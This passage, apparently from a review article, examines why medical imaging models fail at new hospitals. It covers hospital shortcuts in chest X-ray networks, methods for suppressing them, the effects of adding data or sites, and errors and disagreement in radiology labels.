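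The experiment does not prove that any image network uses the shortcut. Image networks never receive the file size, although traces of compression may remain in the pixels. The eight pretrained networks ranked the official test images well, so they must have learned much that was unrelated to the file differences. But with thresholds chosen on images from the training pool, they wrongly flagged 33 to 44 per cent of the healthy children. The healthy test images were also much easier to distinguish from the healthy training images (AUC 0.898) than the pneumonia test images were from the pneumonia training images (0.664). Both results are consistent with the networks relying partly on how the healthy training images looked, but another difference between the two groups of healthy children could also explain them.

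### Can training methods suppress shortcuts?

If a different way of training could make networks ignore shortcuts, the composition of the dataset would matter less. In *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) tested this with an artificial link between hospital and disease. They trained a ResNet-18 to detect enlarged hearts on X-rays from the Spanish dataset PadChest and from NIH. In the training data, 90 per cent of the patients from one source were ill and 90 per cent of those from the other were healthy. They reversed this link in the test data. For comparison, they also trained and tested with no link.

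They tried five methods that discourage the network from using the edges of the image, where they expected traces of the hospital to be. The table gives the mean AUC over ten seeds.

| Training method | Link, reversed at test | No link |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Scrambling the edges of training images | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| GradMask (penalises sensitivity to the edges) | 0.74 | 0.94 |
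| ActDiff (penalises internal differences between scrambled and full images) | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Adversarial (a second network tries to tell scrambled from full images) | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Right for the Right Reasons (another penalty on edge sensitivity) | 0.57 | 0.93 |

The link lowered the AUC by 0.23, and the best method recovered only 0.07 of this. Even that gain is probably optimistic, because the researchers tuned the methods on validation data in which the link was already reversed, which a developer without outside data could not do. Blocking the edges may have helped so little because, as the recognition experiments showed, the heart and lung region alone is enough to identify the source.

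The same methods worked better on another shortcut. When Viviano and colleagues linked pneumonia to the direction of the X-ray beam, ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.20 on a test set where that link was reversed, meaning the network usually scored patients without pneumonia above those with it. ActDiff raised the AUC to 0.68, not far below the 0.76 that ordinary training reached on data without the link. On those data, however, ActDiff lowered the AUC to 0.60. Using ActDiff as a precaution could therefore reduce accuracy if the data contain no shortcut.

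Newer methods do better when developers can label the shortcut. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs on X-rays from CheXpert. They selected the training images so that 95 per cent showed either men with fluid or women without it, and reversed this pattern in one test. Ordinary training scored an AUC of 0.46 on the reversed test. Rebalancing, which shows the rare combinations more often during training, scored 0.84. A method called MINE, which divides the network's internal representation into a part for the disease and a part for sex and penalises any information they share, scored about the same, at 0.85. An adversarial method scored 0.64.

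Müller and Berens conclude that combining rebalancing with a penalty of this kind works best. Their X-ray results hardly support this, since the best combination also scored 0.85. Their results on retinal scans do support it. The shortcut in those scans was an artificial image filter, and adding a penalty on the statistical dependence between the two parts raised the score from 0.90 with rebalancing alone to 0.98. Neither experiment used the hospital as the shortcut, and a hospital may leave many more traces in an image than a single filter does.

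Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, corrected a trained network's output without changing the network. The shortcut they studied was the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network that relies on drains can miss patients who have not yet been treated. They adjusted the scores separately for patients with and without drains, as if a collapsed lung were equally common in both groups. In the formula for hospitals A and B, this removes the difference between the groups' first terms and keeps ln L.

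Before the correction, the AUC was 0.23 for patients who broke the pattern (a collapsed lung without a drain, or a drain without a collapsed lung) and 0.995 for those who followed it. Afterwards it was 0.73 for both, though the test set had only 100 images. The network had evidently learned real signs of disease as well as the shortcut. The correction's effect on overall accuracy depends on how many patients break the pattern. The method also requires knowing each new patient's group. This is feasible when groups are defined by whether a patient has a drain. When they are defined by hospital, a patient from a new hospital fits none of the groups in the training data, so it is unclear which correction to apply.

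### Are these methods data fixes or model fixes?

Müller and Berens classify rebalancing as a data method and the penalties as model methods. Rebalancing adds no patients, but it effectively changes the dataset's composition by altering the proportions in which patients appear during training. Most of the penalties belong to the training configuration, because they change the training objective and leave the main network unchanged. MINE also changes the architecture slightly by dividing the final representation in two. Kina and Petersen's correction is applied after training and changes neither the data nor the architecture. None of these results is evidence for choosing a transformer over a convolutional network, or the reverse.

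Most of the successful methods also require developers to know which cue to suppress and to have a label for it on every training image. These methods also need a training set that includes some patients in whom the cue does not accompany its usual diagnosis. In Müller and Berens' experiment, such patients supplied only 5 per cent of the images, and rebalancing still recovered most of the lost performance.

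Rebalancing cannot help when all the COVID-19 images come from one group of hospitals and all the healthy images come from another, because there are no exceptions to show the model more often. A penalty that removes all information about the source would also remove the information about the disease, since the two match exactly in the training data. Janizek told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that techniques for milder cases do not work when the link between COVID-19 and the data source is perfect. Developers would have to collect new images, either of healthy patients from the hospitals that supplied the COVID-19 cases or of COVID-19 patients from the hospitals that supplied the healthy ones.

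## Does training on more hospitals or more varied patients help?

Adding images from a second hospital usually makes the training set larger, adds a site, and shifts the mix of cases, perhaps towards older patients or larger tumours. If 5,000 scans from five hospitals produce a better model than 1,000 scans from one, the team might have done just as well with 5,000 scans from the first hospital, or with 1,000 better-chosen ones. To find out which change helped, researchers have to vary one and hold the other two as steady as they can.

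### More cases from the same sources

A data-scaling curve shows how performance on a fixed test set changes with the number of training cases. Truzman, Lambon Ralph and Halai (2026), in *Automated Lesion Segmentation of Stroke MRI Using nnU-Net*, measured one for networks that outline old strokes on MRI scans. They trained nnU-Net on random subsets of ATLAS, a collection of 655 scans from 33 research cohorts, and tested it on two outside collections, ARC (228 people with language difficulties after a stroke) and CCNRP (204 people with various brain lesions). The median Dice score rose from 73.9 per cent with 218 training scans to 76.2 with 436 and 77.4 with 655.

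Truzman and colleagues conclude that there is little to gain beyond a few hundred scans. The second step did add only half as much as the first, for the same number of extra scans. But the gain per doubling was fairly steady, at 2.3 points for the first step and the equivalent of 2.0 for the second. The three results fit the formula

Dice ≈ 73.9 + 2.2 log₂(n/218),

where n is the number of training scans. If the pattern continued, another two points would take about 1,300 scans. Three results are too few to establish a curve, but they don't show that it has flattened.

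Adding more patients from one source can also stop improving accuracy on scans from other sources. *The Impact of Domain Shift on Left and Right Ventricle Segmentation* (2021) trained networks on heart scans of 30, 60, 120 and 240 people and tested them on scans from other sources. For most pairs of training and test sources, accuracy rose with each increase. For two pairs it peaked at 120 people and then fell, perhaps because the networks had begun to fit details specific to the training source.

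A shortage of cases can look like a difference between hospitals. *CrossPan* (2026), a benchmark for outlining the pancreas on MRI, trained networks on scans from two centres and tested them at others. The differences in Dice score between centres shrank as the training set grew, and varied less with larger test sets. Some of the "domain gap" in earlier studies may therefore come from small samples.

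The coronary angiogram benchmark has a similar problem. When the researchers tested on each centre after training on the others, ConvNeXt V2, the network that matched most of its rivals with half the data, scored 53.9 per cent at Centre 1 and 38.0 at Centre 2. But Centre 2 supplied more than half of the images, so testing on it left 279 for training, compared with 606 when Centre 1 was left out. Scores varied less between networks than between centres. Averaged over the five centres, the four networks scored between 42.5 and 46.7.

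The best type of model can also depend on the number of training patients. *Scaling behaviours of deep learning and linear algorithms* compared linear regression with deep learning for predicting stroke severity. With 100 training patients, the linear model explained 27.9 per cent of the variation in severity and deep learning explained 25.0 per cent. With 300 they were about equal, and with 900 the linear model explained 31.6 per cent and deep learning 33.7 per cent. A ranking of architectures at one dataset size can therefore reverse with more data.

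### The same number of cases from more hospitals

In *A multicenter clinical AI system study for detection and diagnosis*, Ying, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran one of the few experiments that vary the number of hospitals while keeping the number of cases fixed. Their system finds lesions on CT scans of the liver and sorts them into seven types, such as cysts, abscesses and several cancers. They trained one version on 3,167 cases from a single hospital in Hangzhou and another on 3,167 cases drawn at random from 15 hospitals. They tested both at three hospitals that had supplied no training data. The table gives the percentage of lesions classified correctly by each version and by two others trained on the full dataset of 6,901 patients.

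| Training data and model | Zhangzhou | Quzhou | Ningbo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,167 cases, one hospital | 84.6 | 81.0 | 80.1 | 81.9 |
| 3,167 cases, 15 hospitals | 89.1 | 82.6 | 81.3 | 84.3 |
| Full dataset, 15 hospitals | 87.2 | 85.6 | 82.8 | 85.2 |
| Full dataset, without the phase interaction module | 86.8 | 82.6 | 80.1 | 83.2 |

Drawing the training cases from 15 hospitals raised accuracy at all three outside hospitals, by 2.4 points on average. This is the clearest evidence here that more sites help, but most of the gain came from Zhangzhou, and the confidence intervals at the other two hospitals overlap heavily.

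Part of the gain may also come from the mix of cases, because Ying and colleagues fixed the number of cases but not the proportion of each disease. Abscesses made up 17 per cent of the lesions at Zhangzhou but less than 3 per cent at Quzhou and Ningbo. If the sample from 15 hospitals contained more abscesses than the one from Hangzhou, training on it would have helped most at Zhangzhou.

The last row shows the effect of removing part of the architecture, the phase interaction module. This module lets the network combine information from scans taken at different times after the patient receives contrast dye. Without it, average accuracy fell by 2.0 points, almost as much as when the network was trained on data from one hospital instead of 15.

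A smaller experiment found a weaker effect from training on several sites. *Deep Learning-Based Diffusion MRI Tractography* (2025) describes a network that traces bundles of nerve fibres in the brain. Its average Dice score was 64.5 per cent when it was trained on 20 people from six sites, and 62.7 per cent when it was trained on 20 people from Site 1 alone. The six-site training set gave scores 1.8 points higher on people from the other five sites and 1.7 points higher on people from Site 1. Training on scans from the other sites is unlikely to explain the improvement at Site 1, so the 20 people from six sites may have been a better sample. The difference could also be due to chance, since there were only 28 test subjects.

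Studies in which the training set grows with the number of sites usually find larger benefits. In *Fighting the scanner effect in brain MRI segmentation* (2022), the gap between internal and external performance shrank and eventually disappeared as the number of training sites rose from one to 70. Each site added 15 scans, so the training set also grew about seventyfold. *Exploring the limits of localization* predicted kidney injury from patient records with data from one to 23 hospitals, testing 100 random selections of hospitals for each number of hospitals. About half of the total gain in AUC came with the first four hospitals.

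Changing how a network is trained can sometimes replace adding more sites. *Domain generalization in deep learning for contrast-enhanced imaging* (2021) trained networks on heart scans from one to four centres. Adding centres improved the average Dice score, but brought no further gain when the researchers used data augmentation (random changes to the training images). Similarly, in the glaucoma study, adjusting the colours raised the average external AUC but pooling two datasets did not. Augmentation may therefore be able to replace extra sites if sites differ mainly in how their images look, though it cannot supply examples of a disease that the first hospital never sees.

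### When a second hospital makes the model worse

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether adding a hospital to the training data helps in the most favourable case, where the model will be used at that hospital. They used four large chest X-ray datasets (MIMIC, CheXpert, NIH and PadChest) and treated each as one hospital. For each of nine labels, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart and "no finding", they trained a DenseNet-121 on one hospital's data and then on two hospitals' data together. This gave 108 settings (four starting hospitals, three possible additions and nine labels), and they trained each model with three seeds.

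They judged the models by worst-group accuracy. For two hospitals and a yes-or-no label, there are four groups of patients: those with and without the disease at each hospital. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four accuracies:

min over h and y of Pr(prediction = y | hospital = h, true label = y).

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the sensitivities and specificities at the two hospitals. If a model has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.85 at hospital A, and 0.55 and 0.95 at hospital B, its worst-group accuracy is 0.55. Its overall accuracy could still be high despite the low sensitivity at B, particularly if few patients there have the disease.

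When Compton and colleagues added the second hospital to the training data, worst-group accuracy fell in 47 of the 108 settings (43 per cent). This is surprising because the test patients came from the same two hospitals, so the larger training set resembled the test set more closely than the smaller one did. It also contained every image in the smaller set. When the researchers cut the combined set to the size of the original, worst-group accuracy fell in 51 per cent of settings. Some of the benefit of a second hospital therefore came from having more images.

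Adding a second hospital lowered the score in 43 per cent of settings, so the benefit is unreliable. This does not mean that adding a hospital usually does harm, because chance would lower the score in about half of the settings even if the second hospital made no difference. The losses were not random, though, since for most diseases they were larger when the disease was rarer at the added hospital than at the original one. Pneumonia, for example, appears in 6.8 per cent of the MIMIC images but 1.3 per cent of the NIH images.

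Compton and colleagues attribute the losses to networks using the hospital as a shortcut. Such a network should improve for the patients who fit the pattern (ill at the high-rate hospital, healthy at the low-rate one) and get worse for the rest. This happened in 37 of the 47 settings with a loss.

The decision threshold may also be part of the explanation. The median worst-group accuracy was 0.36 for an enlarged heart and 0.16 for pneumonia, whereas a coin toss would give 0.5 in every group. Scores this low suggest that the networks classified nearly everyone as healthy, which tends to happen when the disease is rare and the threshold is not adjusted. Adding a hospital with few ill patients would make this worse. But a threshold that is too high would lower sensitivity at both hospitals, so it would not easily explain the pattern in the 37 settings.

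### Balancing the two hospitals

Compton and colleagues next removed healthy patients from the hospital where the disease was rarer until both hospitals had the same disease rate. Of the 47 settings where adding a second hospital had hurt performance, training on the balanced pair did better than training on the unbalanced pair in 45, and better than training on one hospital in 33. Training on one hospital was still best in the other 14.

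In the 61 settings where the second hospital had helped, balancing lowered worst-group accuracy 26 times, probably because it discards images. With training set size held fixed, the share of settings with a loss fell from 27 to 16 per cent. Balancing helped most when the disease rates were very different, so a team can get some idea of its value from the rates before training.

Both test hospitals supplied training data to the two-hospital models, so these tests do not show how those models would perform at a third hospital. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, the model trained on two hospitals had the highest AUC at a third, despite its shortcut. *Generalizable machine learning models for rapid antimicrobial resistance prediction*, which is not about images, similarly found that models trained on three hospitals consistently beat models trained on one at hospitals they had not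 seen, but that training on one could be better when the test patients came from a training hospital.

Guillon, Biga and colleagues (2024) found the opposite pattern in *Assessing Generalization Capabilities of Malaria Diagnostic Models from Thin Blood Smears*. They trained a network to find infected cells, using 665 microscope photographs from a public collection. At a new hospital, it classified 66 per cent of images correctly. After they added 671 images from that hospital to the training set, it classified 92 per cent correctly. About 200 local images were enough for nearly all of this improvement. At two other hospitals, accuracy stayed at 84 per cent at one and rose from 81 to 84 per cent at the other, a change well within the variation between runs. A team that wants a model to work at one particular hospital may gain more from a few hundred images from there than from thousands from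 elsewhere.

### Which hospital should a team add?

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, look for a way to choose a source before training on it. They argue that new data have two opposing effects. A larger training set reduces the errors that come from having few examples, but data from a different population make the training set less like the patients the model will serve. Suppose a hospital has n₁ cases of its own, which differ from its future patients by an amount δ₁, and adds cases from a source that differs by δ₂. If the differences average in proportion to the number of cases, the combined set of n cases differs by

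δ(n) = (n₁/n)δ₁ + (1 − n₁/n)δ₂.

If δ₁ = 0.1, δ₂ = 0.4 and there are 1,500 local cases, adding 1,500 outside cases raises the difference from 0.1 to 0.25, and adding 4,500 raises it to 0.325. The model gets worse if the larger sample does not make up for this increase.

The formula is a simplification. For the standard measures of difference between populations, the weighted average is only an upper limit, so the true increase can be smaller. Shen and colleagues prove that the difference still grows if the new source is far enough from the target. A larger difference raises a theoretical upper limit on the model's error, but the actual error may stay well below that limit.

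Their rule for choosing a source has three steps:

- Train a simple classifier to tell the candidate hospital's patients from the target hospital's.
- Average the probability it gives, over the candidate's patients, that they come from the candidate hospital. A value around 0.5 means that the two groups look alike, and a value near 1 means that they are easy to tell apart.
- Add the hospitals with the lowest averages first.

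They tested the rule on intensive care records from 12 American hospitals, with 1,500 training patients and 400 test patients from each. The task was to predict which patients would die. For one hospital, training on its own data gave an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised this to 0.855, and adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. A mixture of data from all the hospitals left it at 0.842.

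The evidence for the rule is modest. Across all pairs of hospitals, the correlation between the similarity score and the loss of AUC was only 0.30 in magnitude, so the score accounts for about 9 per cent of the variation. The score still did better than comparisons of patients' age, sex, race or death rates, none of which had a significant correlation. Most of the hospitals had death rates of 5 to 10 per cent, so a test set contained only 20 to 40 deaths, and a change of 0.013 in AUC could easily be chance. Shen and colleagues also compared the best three and worst three hospitals for only two targets, and for one of those targets a neural network improved slightly even with the worst three.

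The rule would probably be harder to use with medical images. Compton and colleagues found that a network could tell MIMIC and CheXpert X-rays from NIH and PadChest ones with 99.6 per cent accuracy, using a central patch of 8 by 8 pixels. A classifier that recognises hospitals this easily would give nearly every candidate a score close to 1, so the scores would not be useful for ranking them.

Another study, *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, supports the general point about similarity. It covers five academic and two community hospitals. Training on all seven raised AUC by about 0.04 on average. But as the researchers fine-tuned the models on more data from the community hospitals, performance at the academic hospitals steadily declined.

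### Changing only the size of the lesions

Truzman and colleagues also tested the effect of the mix of cases in their stroke study. They divided the ATLAS scans into 319 with lesions smaller than 5 cubic centimetres and 336 with larger ones, and trained nnU-Net separately on each group. nnU-Net could select either a standard or a residual U-Net, but the training procedure was otherwise the same. The table gives Dice scores as percentages.

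| Test scans | Trained on small lesions | Trained on large lesions |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, small lesions | 57 | 54 |
| ATLAS, large lesions | 7 | 82 |
| ARC | 1 | 82 |
| CCNRP | 0 | 74 |

The network trained on small lesions failed almost completely on large ones and on both outside collections. The network trained on large lesions did nearly as well on small lesions as the network trained on small lesions did. In the architecture comparisons, networks rarely differed by even 30 points, but here two networks trained with the same software on similar numbers of scans differed by more than 70 points.

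Besides having larger lesions, the second group gave the network more damaged tissue to learn from. Its median lesion was 34 cubic centimetres, compared with 1.1 in the first group, so a typical scan contained about 30 times as much damaged tissue. Its lesions also varied more in size, from 5 to about 400 cubic centimetres. The experiment is an extreme case, since few teams would leave out every lesion above 5 cubic centimetres.

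Training on the 336 scans with large lesions gave a median Dice score of 77.3 per cent on the two outside collections combined, compared with 77.4 for all 655 scans and 76.2 for the 436 randomly chosen scans on the scaling curve. The 319 scans with small lesions therefore added almost nothing for these test patients, whose lesions were mostly larger than those in ATLAS. They might be more useful to a hospital that mainly sees small strokes.

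Lesion size can also make one dataset look better than another. A network trained on the full ATLAS collection scored 73 per cent on CCNRP, but a network trained on CCNRP scored only 50 per cent on ATLAS. Truzman and colleagues then picked 204 ATLAS scans with the same range of lesion sizes as CCNRP. The scores became 66 and 63, and the difference was no longer significant. The network trained on CCNRP had scored poorly largely because ATLAS contains many small lesions, which are hard to outline. *A Robust Ensemble Algorithm for Ischemic Stroke Lesion Segmentation* (2024) similarly reports an algorithm that did as well at a new centre as at one of its two training centres, but worse at the other, where the lesions were smaller.

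Varying which side of the brain was damaged made little difference. Networks trained only on strokes in the left half scored 74.4 per cent on the outside collections, those trained only on strokes in the right half scored 75.0 per cent, and those trained on scans with damage on both sides scored 74.0 per cent. This is probably because nnU-Net includes mirror images in its training by default.

A network trained on the 228 ARC scans, all with damage on the left, scored 0.2 per cent on the other two collections. The small number of scans does not explain this failure, because a network trained on 218 random ATLAS scans scored 73.9 per cent on its outside tests. The ARC scans were noisier, and an expert had outlined the lesions on a different type of MRI scan from the one the network received. Truzman and colleagues suspect the image quality, but did not test its effect separately.

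Varied training data can also make up for a shortage of scans of the target type. *MosaicMRI* (2026) trained networks to reconstruct images of joints and bones from raw scanner signals. The dataset had few pelvis scans, and a network trained on hip scans reconstructed pelvis images better than one trained on pelvis scans. For both a U-Net and a transformer, training on all body parts together usually worked better than training on the target body part alone.

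### Ovarian tumours at twenty centres

A study of ovarian tumours shows how well a model can do when its training data come from many places. Christiansen, Konuk and colleagues (2025), in *International multicenter validation of AI-driven ultrasound detection of ovarian cancer*, collected 17,119 ultrasound images of 3,652 patients from 20 centres in eight countries. For each of 19 centres, they trained a transformer on data from the other centres and tested it on the one left out. They compared the results with those of 66 doctors who looked at the same images. The models had an F1 score of 83.5 per cent, against 79.5 for expert examiners and 74.1 for non-experts. The models did better than the experts at all but two of the centres.

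The way the centres collected their cases may have helped. Each centre was asked for at least 50 consecutive malignant tumours and at least 50 benign ones examined at about the same time. This probably kept the share of cancers more similar between centres than in the public chest X-ray datasets, so the network would have gained less from recognising the centre. The aim was to avoid bias from changes in equipment and practice over time, but the effect resembles that of Compton and colleagues' balancing, and no images had to be discarded.

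Christiansen and colleagues did not train models on data from fewer centres, so the study cannot show how much the number of centres contributed. The equipment was also less varied than the list of countries suggests, since General Electric machines produced 92 per cent of the images. The researchers credit the transformer as well as the data, but convolutional networks trained for comparison performed only slightly worse.

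## How much of the failure comes from the labels?

Adding a hospital to the training data also adds that hospital's labels, and two hospitals may define "pneumonia" differently. When a model fails at a new site, its predictions may be wrong. Some may also be correct by the training hospital's definition but counted as errors because the new hospital uses a different definition or has incorrect labels.

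### How researchers obtain labels

Most large chest X-ray datasets take their labels from radiologists' existing reports. Software searches each report for words such as "effusion" and for negations such as "no" or "without". *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs* (2019) describes 377,110 images with labels from two such programs. The program in *CheXpert* (2019) looks for 14 observations and also records when the radiologist was uncertain.

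The labelling software can misread a sentence. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan) includes a report that rules out pneumonia but that the software labelled as pneumonia. Even software that read every sentence correctly would reproduce the gaps in the reports. *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (Oakden-Rayner, 2019) points out that radiologists often leave out findings that the referring doctor already knows about or does not need, and sometimes write only that nothing has changed since the last X-ray.

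A single radiologist can instead label each image directly. For MURA, a collection of 40,561 X-rays of the arm and hand, Stanford's radiologists marked each study as normal or abnormal while writing their usual reports. The dataset's documentation does not define "abnormal", and many of the radiologists apparently took it to mean abnormal for the patient's age. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, reread 714 cases and found that 92 per cent of those with fractures had been labelled abnormal, but only 60 per cent of those with joint degeneration.

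Using a panel of readers reduces the effect of individual errors, but it is expensive. CheXpert's test set, which five radiologists labelled by consensus, has only 500 studies. A panel that sees only the image also lacks the patient's history, which often determines whether a shadow counts as pneumonia.

Labels based on biopsies, laboratory tests and later outcomes reflect the disease most directly. They exist only for patients whom doctors chose to test or follow, so people with mild disease may be missing. They can also mark an image as positive when it shows no sign of the disease, as with a COVID-19 patient whose lungs look clear.

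### How often do radiologists reject the labels?

Oakden-Rayner checked 50 images for each label in the NIH dataset, first accepting any label that was at all plausible and then applying a stricter rule closer to clinical practice. Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to accept or reject the labels of 120 MIMIC images and 120 CheXpert images, 20 for each label. The table gives the percentage of labels they accepted.

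| Label | NIH, generous rule | NIH, clinical rule | MIMIC, two readers | CheXpert, two readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 76 | 62 | 85 and 80 | 85 and 75 |
| Enlarged heart | 70 | 52 | 80 and 95 | 50 and 65 |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 74 | 70 | 55 and 70 | 70 and 65 |
| Pneumonia | 60 | 50 | 45 and 40 | 35 and 15 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 90 | 90 | 30 and 40 | 20 and 40 |
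| Oedema (fluid in the lung) | 76 | 40 | not checked | not checked |
| Infiltration | 66 | 36 | not checked | not checked |
| Emphysema | 14 | 10 | not checked | not checked |

With 20 to 50 images per label, differences of ten points mean little, but some of the errors are too large to be chance. In 86 per cent of the NIH "emphysema" cases, the patient had subcutaneous emphysema (air trapped under the skin) rather than the lung disease, because the software matched the word without distinguishing the two conditions. The high figure for pneumothorax at NIH is also misleading, because 80 per cent of those patients already had a chest drain, and among the rest Oakden-Rayner accepted only 60 per cent of the labels.

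These checks reveal false alarms but not missed findings, except in the "normal" row. *Deep Learning for Distinguishing Normal versus Abnormal Chest Radiographs* (2020) compares the public labels of 810 NIH images with the majority vote of three radiologists. Among the images in which the majority saw atelectasis, a partial collapse of lung tissue, 68 had the label "atelectasis" and 73 had the label "no finding".

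### Random errors, systematic errors and disagreements

A wrong label does less harm if the errors are random. Let p(x) be the probability that a patient with image x has the disease, and suppose that someone flips each label with probability ε, regardless of the image. The probability that image x now has a positive label is

q(x) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p(x).

As long as ε is below one half, q(x) rises with p(x), so a network that learned q(x) perfectly would still rank patients in the right order. But the errors weaken the signal, so the network needs more images to learn it. If one patient in ten is ill and ε is 0.4, only 14 per cent of patients with a positive label are ill, compared with 7 per cent of those with a negative label.

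Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *GreenRFM*, tested how label errors affect a network trained on labels that a language model had extracted from CT reports. Flipping 40 per cent of the labels at random lowered the network's AUC from 0.856 to 0.529. Flipping all of them gave 0.135, close to 1 minus the original score (0.144), because the network had learned the findings well but with the answers reversed. When the researchers changed only the labels that the language model had marked as uncertain, the AUC stayed at 0.770 or above, even when they replaced those labels at random. This changed fewer labels, so it isn't a fair comparison with flipping 40 per cent of the full set.

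Systematic errors give the same kind of image the same wrong label every time. The network learns the error as part of the task, and more data from the same source reinforce the error. Bassi and colleagues corrected errors of this kind in shortened aorta outlines, with gains of 7 to 10 points at outside hospitals.

Sometimes two hospitals would label the same scan differently without either making an error, which is a form of concept shift. Li and colleagues describe CT scans from the public dataset CT-RATE that were labelled positive for hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach slides up into the chest. When Chinese radiologists reread these scans by their own reporting practice, they considered only 33.9 per cent to show a hernia worth reporting.

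Some of the other two thirds may be ordinary mistakes. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels in a Large-Scale Chest* (Yamagishi, 2026) used a language model to relabel 24,446 CT-RATE reports. The model's labels differed from 3.6 per cent of the existing ones, and radiologists agreed with the model's label in 72 of 97 disputed cases. The overall error rate is low, but for a rare finding, even a few per cent of wrong labels can make up a large share of the positives.

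### One architecture, several hospitals

In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) argue that chest X-ray models fail at new hospitals because of differences in labels rather than in images. They matched 18 findings across several public datasets and trained a DenseNet separately on NIH, PadChest, CheXpert and MIMIC. Each model was an average of three networks with different starting weights. They then tested every model on the other datasets, on X-rays from Indiana, and on two sets of NIH images that other teams had relabelled by hand.

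Enlarged heart, oedema and effusion transferred best. Atelectasis, consolidation (airspaces filled with fluid or other material), emphysema, hernia and lung opacity transferred reasonably well. "Infiltration", a loose term for shadows in the lung, transferred worst, particularly between NIH and PadChest. For pneumonia, the NIH model did badly on the other datasets, and the other models did badly on NIH data but well on one another's, so something about pneumonia at NIH was evidently different.

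A model trained on all the datasets together beat nearly all the others. To find out why, Cohen and colleagues ran a leave-one-dataset-out test. For each dataset, they compared three models on the same test images:

- one trained only on that dataset
- one trained on all the other datasets
- one trained on everything, including that dataset

The pooled model lost its advantage when the tested dataset was left out of training, so variety alone does not explain that advantage. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the model did well because it had seen training data from the same source. This shows that each dataset has learnable characteristics of its own, but not whether the datasets differ in their labels or their images.

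Their main evidence that labels contribute to the failure is that the results were uneven across findings. If only the images had changed, they write, it would be surprising for more than half of the findings to transfer well while the rest varied so much.

Cohen and colleagues also trained one network with a separate output for each finding in each dataset, and added a penalty that pulled the outputs for the same finding together. The outputs for mass, nodule, fibrosis, lung lesion and pleural thickening still differed between datasets. They take this as a sign that the same image features correspond to different labels at different hospitals. However, the network may also represent images from different scanners differently, and would then need different outputs even if the labels meant the same thing. They do not list infiltration, which transferred worst, among the findings whose outputs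 stayed different.

### How well do readers agree?

Cohen and colleagues support their case with evidence that people disagree about the labels too. Plain percentage agreement is a poor measure when a finding is rare, because two readers who call nearly everything normal will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

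where pₒ is the share of cases on which the readers agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them says yes. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose two radiologists read 100 X-rays, each finds pneumonia in 10, and they share only 5 of these. They agree on 90 X-rays, but chance alone would give 82, so kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44.

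The F1 score leaves out the cases that both call healthy. With one reader as the reference, it is

F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the cases both call positive, FP those only the other reader calls positive, and FN those only the reference reader does. In the example it is 10/20, or 50 per cent. The formula is the same as for the Dice score, with patients in place of pixels.

A team at Google asked three readers to relabel some of the NIH images. Cohen and colleagues calculated that the three were not unanimous about airspace opacity in 10 per cent of images, and about nodules or masses in 6 per cent. Any two readers disagreed less often than this, because when three readers are not unanimous, only two of the three possible pairs disagree. On average, a pair disagreed about opacity in roughly 7 per cent of images. About 35 per cent of the Google images that Cohen and colleagues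 used showed opacity, and at that rate kappa would be around 0.85.

Newer studies have found much lower agreement. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) had two radiologists label 650 X-rays from Cambridge without seeing the reports. Kappa was 0.67 for effusion, 0.42 for lung opacity and 0.15 for atelectasis. On images from MIMIC, it was only 0.11 for lung opacity. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026) had three of 17 chest radiologists read each image, and found a kappa of 0.484 for airspace opacity and about 0.74 to 0.81 for most other findings. The values in this second study are probably too high, because each reader was compared with a majority that included their own vote, and all the readers had seen the same AI-suggested labels.

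For pneumonia, the original NIH labels had an F1 score of only about 10 per cent against new ones. Much of the disagreement must come from a difference in definition. The new labels came from a contest in which a radiologist marked each image for lung opacity, and Cohen and colleagues also counted every opacity as pneumonia. Opacity appeared in 32 per cent of the contest images. If the NIH software had flagged pneumonia in, say, 3 per cent of them, the F1 score could not have exceeded 17 per cent even if the radiologists had confirmed every case. The two hand-labelled versions of the NIH images agreed better with each other on opacity, with an F1 score of 73 per cent.

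Cohen and colleagues blame the radiologists who read the images more than the software, partly because the two programs that labelled MIMIC gave conflicting definite answers in at most 0.6 per cent of cases for any finding. But the programs would also agree if they misread the same phrases. Rafferty and Rajan looked up the reports for the 70 CheXpert images on which at least one of their two radiologists had rejected the label. In 64 cases, the report supported the radiologist, so the software had probably misread it. The two radiologists also disagreed with each other on about one image in five, so the software and the radiologists are both partly to blame.

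### Could the images explain the uneven results?

Some findings are harder to see than others, even within one hospital. *CheXNet* (2017) reports AUCs within the NIH dataset of 0.925 for an enlarged heart, 0.864 for effusion, 0.768 for pneumonia and 0.735 for infiltration. The order is much the same as in the transfer experiment. This doesn't show whether the difficulty of the findings or their labels explain the order, because inconsistent labels would also lower the AUC within a single dataset.

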